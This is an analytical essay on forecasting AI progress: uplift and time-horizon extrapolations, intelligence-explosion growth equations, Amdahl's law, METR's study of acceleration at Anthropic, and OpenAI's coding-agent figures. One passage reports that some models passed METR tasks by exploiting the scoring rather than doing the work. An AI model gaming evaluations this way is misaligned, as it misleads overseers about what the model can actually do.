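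They therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Uplift is 1 when AI is no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

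The starting uplift is uncertain. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.2 in August gives a date of May 2029 for the automated coder, while an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. These dates are 20 months apart, whereas the disputed setting in the horizon model produces a spread of 21 years.

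People are poor judges of their own speed, though. Patel asked Amodei about a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Lifland and colleagues reply that a steady bias in self-reports would distort the level of uplift more than its growth rate. But the bias could easily grow as staff became more enthusiastic about the tools.

The August forecasts combined uplift with time horizons and company revenue, and each forecaster decided how much weight to give each method.

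| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three used the same model and largely the same evidence, yet their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

### When AI does the research

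Faster coding matters to these forecasts mainly because AI companies use software engineers to build AI. To see whether that feedback would make progress accelerate, let A be the efficiency of AI software, defined so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

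dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero when new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

As long as people do the research, L doesn't depend directly on A. Once AI can do all of it, the labour available is the number of copies the chips can run, so L = C·A, where C is computing power. Putting that into the equation gives

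dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this simplifies to dA/dt = k·A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | Same as the last | Exponential |
| 1.15 | 10% shorter than the last | Superexponential |
| 2 | Half as long as the last | Superexponential, and much steeper |

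An r of 1.15 gives the same curve that AI 2027 assumed for time horizons. In general, r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning additional AI researchers speed up progress more than the increasing scarcity of ideas slows it.

Forecasters can estimate r before AI automates anything. If human research effort grows at a steady rate, the first equation implies that software eventually improves at λ/β times that rate. So if software has improved faster than research effort has grown, λ/β is above 1 and so is r.

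Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that language models' efficiency doubled about every six months, a compromise between roughly eight months for training and roughly four months for the cost of running a model. The training figure ignores improvements made after pre-training, while the running-cost figure also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than that number was growing. In their model, an AI that automated all AI research would therefore cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up even on a fixed stock of chips.

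Doubling every six months means a fourfold gain each year, and no profession grows that fast for long. On this measure, the estimate has a lot of room for error. The margin is smaller in some other fields. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every 15 months, or about 1.7x a year, and nearly half of the algorithm families across computer science have barely improved in decades.

A more serious problem is that AI research also uses experiments, and companies have increased their computing power much faster than their staff. Suppose experiments are the scarce input and the compute for them has grown about 5x a year, as training compute has. If software improves fourfold a year, λ/β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, so r is below 1 and growth on a fixed stock of chips gradually slows.

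Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments. This eases the bottleneck, but if L stands for experiments, the calculation already includes this effect, because C·A is then the number of experiments the chips can run. The result therefore depends on whether people or experiments have been limiting research, which is hard to determine from past data because companies added both at once.

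Automation could still speed up progress dramatically if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson expect that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would speed up research at once. Suppose progress becomes ten times faster and r is 0.8. The doubling time for software efficiency drops from six months to about 18 days, and each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Growth slows to its old pace after about three years, and by then software is 100,000 times more efficient, unless it reaches a ceiling first.

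### The work that AI does not speed up

All of this assumes that AI does the whole of the research. Before then, the remaining human work limits the gain, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-day project go ten times faster, that part takes 8 days instead of 80. The rest still takes 20 days, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the project could go at most 5 times faster.

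| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10x faster | Speed-up if AI is 100x faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

In the last column, automating the final 1% doubles the speed of the whole project. Full automation can therefore work as a threshold even if AI takes over one task at a time at a steady pace. The gap between checkable work and judgement matters so much to these forecasts for the same reason. If choosing which experiments to run takes up a fifth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, superhuman programming makes research at most five times faster.

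The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If programming took almost no time, researchers would probably write more code and use it to avoid some of the slower work, so the real gain could be higher.

Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law when he gave Patel his estimate that coding models were making Anthropic 15–20% faster overall. Under that law, a gain of this size could come from AI doubling the speed of about 30% of the work, or making about a sixth of it ten times faster. A constant 20% gain would shorten a doubling time of seven months to just under six and leave the growth exponential. But Amodei thought the gain was growing. He guessed that it had been about 5% six months earlier, and he described it as going "10%, 20%, 25%, 40%" as the company removed the remaining obstacles.

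His two guesses imply a faster takeoff than the "soft" one he described. If the gain went from 5% to 15–20% in half a year, it tripled or quadrupled. If it kept growing at that rate, progress by November 2026 would be 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as without AI. Two offhand guesses are a poor basis for a trend, but a gradual process can still become very fast within a year.

### The November 2026 forecasts

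The AI Futures Project's forecasters revised their views sharply in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, slightly below the range implied by Amodei's guesses. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The forecasters stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees don't provide.

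Their new forecasts are for when AI will become a superhuman researcher, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without any AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

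They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
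| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

None of these methods relies mainly on time horizons, so the disputed assumption about easier doublings matters much less than it did in 2025. But the methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem.

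The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the few simulations in which research had already sped up by 1.7x. In a model with feedback, those tend to be the simulations in which everything goes fastest. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2x in May, the dates got later. Because so few simulations reached 1.7x, the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a doubtful guide to what comes next, or METR's estimate may be too high. The forecasters looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

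The blogger Zvi was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agreed with the move towards earlier dates but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He noted that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date a great deal. He also thought that much of what METR reported should already have been clear from the companies' own statements.

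Naam disagrees more fundamentally. He says the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This counts most against forecasts based on time horizons. It also counts against the November forecasts, because we would expect AI that greatly speeds up research to complete longer research tasks. However, the two findings concern different companies, and AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks.

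### How an acceleration ends

Even if r is above 1, the growth equation must fail before A reaches infinity. It treats feedback as continuous, but developers have to finish one improvement before the next can build on it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time from one improvement to the next the "generation time".

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. This works only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero. If every doubling takes at least a month, only a limited number fit into any period, so speed stays finite.

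Growth can still be superexponential with a minimum generation time, since each round could multiply capability by more than the last. Suppose instead that each round only doubles capability. The first round takes eight months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of one month.

| Month | Capability with no minimum | Capability with a one-month minimum |
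|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | Infinite | 32 |
| 20 | – | 512 |

The two columns are identical for 15 months. After that, capability in the last column doubles every month, eight times as fast as at the beginning, but the rate of doubling stops increasing. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends upwards and then straightens at a steeper angle.

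How short a round can be depends on what the AI is improving. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, a better pre-training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they should run out unless the slower ones keep pace. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, and Lifland and colleagues report that this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

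The steeper exponential would also have to end. If capability in the last example had a logistic ceiling at a million times its starting level, the inflection point would come around month 31, and growth would then slow towards zero. The ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training data on some kinds of work. It could also apply to only some abilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that even unlimited effective compute might leave AI worse than humans at tasks whose results can't be scored automatically.

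Progress could therefore start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each round, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off. The acceleration and saturation readings would then both be right about different years. The arrival reading depends on whether the ceiling is above the level of human experts, which these equations don't determine.

Measuring the speed of progress during the acceleration would not show how far it will go. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, growth would be superexponential but would never reach infinity. A short series of such measurements fits many equations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and RL.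 It adds that research could become dangerously fast without accelerating, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

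## What the trend data show so far

If progress is levelling off, METR's time horizon should take longer and longer to double, and the best models should gain fewer ECI points each year. If AI has crossed a threshold into faster progress, the doubling time should have shortened and the yearly gain should have grown. The third reading, arrival, is compatible with any trend in these rates.

The timing of a change in slope, and which measures show it, can also help identify the cause. If models crossed a threshold in general ability, the slope should change on many different measures at about the same time. If developers found a better way to train models on checkable tasks, the slope should change only on benchmarks made up of such tasks. If AI is speeding up research at one company, the slope should change first for that company's scores. This should happen some months after its researchers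 began to rely on AI, because a better idea affects a score only once someone has trained a model with it.

### METR's doubling times since 2025

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it released a second version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models on the new set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

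| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The 196 days in the last column relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, as we would expect if progress is speeding up. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold for one that doubles every 89 days.

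The new tasks explain part of the speed-up. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the slope steeper even though the models were the same. METR described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". But the doubling time also falls from 196 to 109 days within the original set of tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

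On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements of publicly available models. According to Newsroom America, they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The same article gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months. Horizons have therefore grown faster since about 2024 than before, and the doubling time shows no sign of lengthening, as it would if progress were levelling off. It is much less clear whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

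### The bend in the ECI

Epoch AI found a similar change in its own index, the ECI. The best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies about 8 points a year in the earlier period.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. Both doubling times are close to METR's, though ECI and METR's horizon are not fully independent measures.

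Epoch AI attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, which first appeared five months after the date when the fitted trend bends. Only a few models a year set a new record, so that date could easily be wrong by five months.

Growth since then looks fairly steady. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Under the five-point rule, these rates correspond to doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months. Either a single switch to a faster exponential or the temporary boost from scaling up RL would produce rates like these.

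Revenue can be used to measure acceleration without benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he adds that OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does.

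Suppose one company's revenue starts at 30 and grows 3.5x a year, while another's starts at 10 and grows 10x a year. Their combined revenue grows 5.1x in the first year and 6.7x in the second. A chart of the best AI score can steepen for a similar reason when a fast-improving company overtakes the leader.

### How easily a bend can mislead

Analysts often choose the date of a bend after looking at the data. Suppose growth has been steady and an analyst checks ten possible dates, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The analyst can correct for this by running the same search on simulated data with no bend and counting how often it finds one.

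The 2024 speed-up is probably more than an artefact of a conveniently chosen date, because it also held up when Epoch AI tested its curves on data it had not used to fit them.

Individual models can still distort the recent trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5.2's horizon was 6 hours, that range is consistent with anything from no progress to more than three doublings in two months. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

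The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that 19 of the software tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

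Cheating is another source of error. METR dropped or rewrote some tasks in January, partly because models could easily pass them by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. With β equal to 1, METR's formula gives an AI that passes 67% of eight-hour tasks a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If a quarter of those passes were cheats and METR counted them as failures, the pass rate would drop to 50% and the horizon to 8 hours. That difference equals four months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Counting cheats as failures would also change the slope of the trend if newer models cheated more often than older ones.

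Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less for the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for people's failed attempts and for uncertain or guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

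ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Outsiders can test only the models that companies release. The main evidence for a second, more recent acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had built but not released. Four METR researchers studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November.

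METR had unusually broad access. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and RL, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

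METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement was similar but more cautious. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The ECI sped up around the start of that earlier period, so a doubling would come on top of that acceleration.

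Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7x. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. Zvi argues that the unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump with no change in the rate of progress after it, though the public models alone could support that reading.

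### Why METR ruled out compute and credited AI

METR, which had seen Anthropic's figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was still adding compute, but steady exponential growth in compute would only have kept the score rising at its old rate.

Suppose a company's compute had been growing 5x a year and all of its progress came from compute. To make progress 1.9 times as fast, compute would have had to grow 5^1.9, or about 21x, a year. If better algorithms had instead supplied half of the earlier progress and kept improving at the same rate, compute would have had to grow about 90x a year. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 2.5x a year.

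METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at the time of the report, though it called that number very uncertain. At that share, if the total speed-up were 1.9x, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The published evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked.

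METR also wrote that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the bend appears. So even on METR's account, AI may not have started the acceleration, though it later became the main cause. Anthropic's staff said AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than making fully autonomous contributions, with some signs that this could soon change.

In informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people answered without much thought.

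METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the summary, includes METR's acknowledgement that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

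Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

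Critics also question METR's independence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR needs the company's cooperation to get access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

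In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited was too small and badly framed. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration. These public criticisms make it unlikely that METR is deliberately flattering Anthropic, but they don't replace the missing data.

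### Whether the doubling is real

Toby Ord argues that the scores partly reflect a one-off jump in ability, since Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models and such a run usually brings one. Allowing for that jump, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4x.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's index used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19 points in the latest year. For the underlying rate to be 1.4 times the old one, 5 of those points, about a quarter of the year's gain, would have to come from a jump due to Mythos's size. The two explanations predict different results for later models, because after a one-off jump the slope should return to its old value.

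The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. That is a fair answer about METR's reasoning, but outsiders can't check it. METR did repeat the score analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up.

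Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this explanation on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result was right.

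Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, are less convinced. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute does not fully rebut this, since spending also covers staff, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents is hard to classify because it is both an input that a company buys and how AI does research.

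Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged, in its IPO filing, that it crossed its own threshold for AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The filing cites the company's current pace and what it expects from its next models. A company selling shares has a reason to sound impressive, but crossing this threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security measures.

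We think progress at Anthropic has probably sped up at least somewhat since October 2025, because even on Ord's sceptical reading it is 40% faster than before. The case for a full doubling of the pace depends much more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### OpenAI's figures

In November OpenAI published more detailed results from its own researchers' use of coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

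Success still varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reported a 35% success rate for launching training runs, less than half the rate for monitoring them. It also warned that staff may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff started delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

The agents do far more work than they used to. Their daily running time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 eight-hour days. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computation a day in October, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months.

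The specialists who worked on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said people still supplied most of the main ideas behind the models. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed solutions with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam uses figures like these to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents can handle, with 80% reliability, tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

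His finding that horizons inside OpenAI are growing more slowly than METR's trend depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. We can use METR's formula to convert OpenAI's two success rates for each month into rough horizons if we assume that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' time ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
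| β, how sharply success falls with length | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both results follow from the drop in β. The agents completed many more long tasks, but task length predicted their success less well, so an employee who needs 80% reliability gained little.

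The estimates in the 80% row are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend a curve drawn through two points to tasks much shorter than either. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Still, the calculation shows how Naam and METR can both be right, since progress at 50% can keep pace with METR's trend while Naam's gap at 80% grows.

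Other evidence supports Naam's view of how capable models are now. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores.

The usual reply is that the trends matter more than the current level. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who argues that several measures, including METR's time horizon and the ECI, show rapid exponential growth, and that extending those trends gives very short timelines. Rapid growth closes a fixed gap quickly, but this reply does not address Naam's claim that the gap is growing.

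Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR noted that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not begun rising much faster, even as AI began to solve famous open problems. Cotra pointed out in March that AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had very precise specifications, which most work lacks, so they show what AI can do when someone has defined the problem clearly.

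### Forecasts with dates

Cotra's careful forecast for 2026 quickly went out of date. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up.

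Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and was estimated at 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that the measure would still be meaningful for tasks that long. A month-long software project often splits into smaller jobs for several people, so an AI that can reliably finish 80-hour jobs might be able to keep making progress on much larger projects.

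METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, at least 16 hours, was already above the bottom of Cotra's January range. Naam reports that Todd converted Anthropic's index scores into task lengths and put the best available models at 30–40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is above Cotra's January median but well below her March guess. Todd extrapolated the figure from test scores rather than measuring performance on tasks of that length.

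AI 2027 did well on some measures and badly on others. Its superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, and another forum user called this strong evidence against the line. But Naam's chart shows Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early.

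| Measure | AI 2027's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 4 hours in early 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| Speed of AI research | Doubled by early 2027 | Possibly doubled at Anthropic by October 2026 |
| Length of real research tasks | Months by late 2026 | More than 100 times shorter, by Naam's estimate |

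The scenario looks too cautious judging by the third row alone, and wildly exaggerated judging by the fourth alone. The third row depends on METR's redacted report, and the fourth compares a forecast about METR-style tasks with a different kind of work.

Sceptics of a rapid speed-up also made mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, but after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Horizons passed the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' sigmoid almost as soon as the paper came out.

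### Generalisation, automated research or neither

RL training could explain the 2024 speed-up without better generalisation or automated research. Developers had begun to train reasoning models with RL on checkable tasks, and both METR's horizon and the ECI weight such tasks heavily. Rapidly growing RL compute would raise the scores even if the models improved only at tasks similar to those they had practised.

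If models had started to generalise much better, we would expect their weakest kinds of work to catch up with their strongest. OpenAI's agents were still about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring a training run as at writing code to run a finished model, and results on METR's judgement tasks were similarly uneven. The fall in β between March and October, if it is real, suggests that the agents' performance was becoming more uneven.

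Automated research is a better-supported explanation, with most of the evidence coming from Anthropic. It fits the timing of the later acceleration and what staff told METR. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also offers some direct evidence that newer models speed up technical work. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

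Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but it covers only one task with an easily measured result. By Amdahl's law, if this kind of work took up half the time in a research project, doing that work 1.8 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.3 times as fast.

OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Its agents now do about 11 times as much work per researcher as they did at the start of its series, but its recent progress of 16.4 points a year is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 14 points. The difference is smaller partly because that estimate covers some of the same months. Research done in the autumn also may not affect a model until 2027. Alternatively, AI may speed up research less than Anthropic's numbers suggest, and some of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up.
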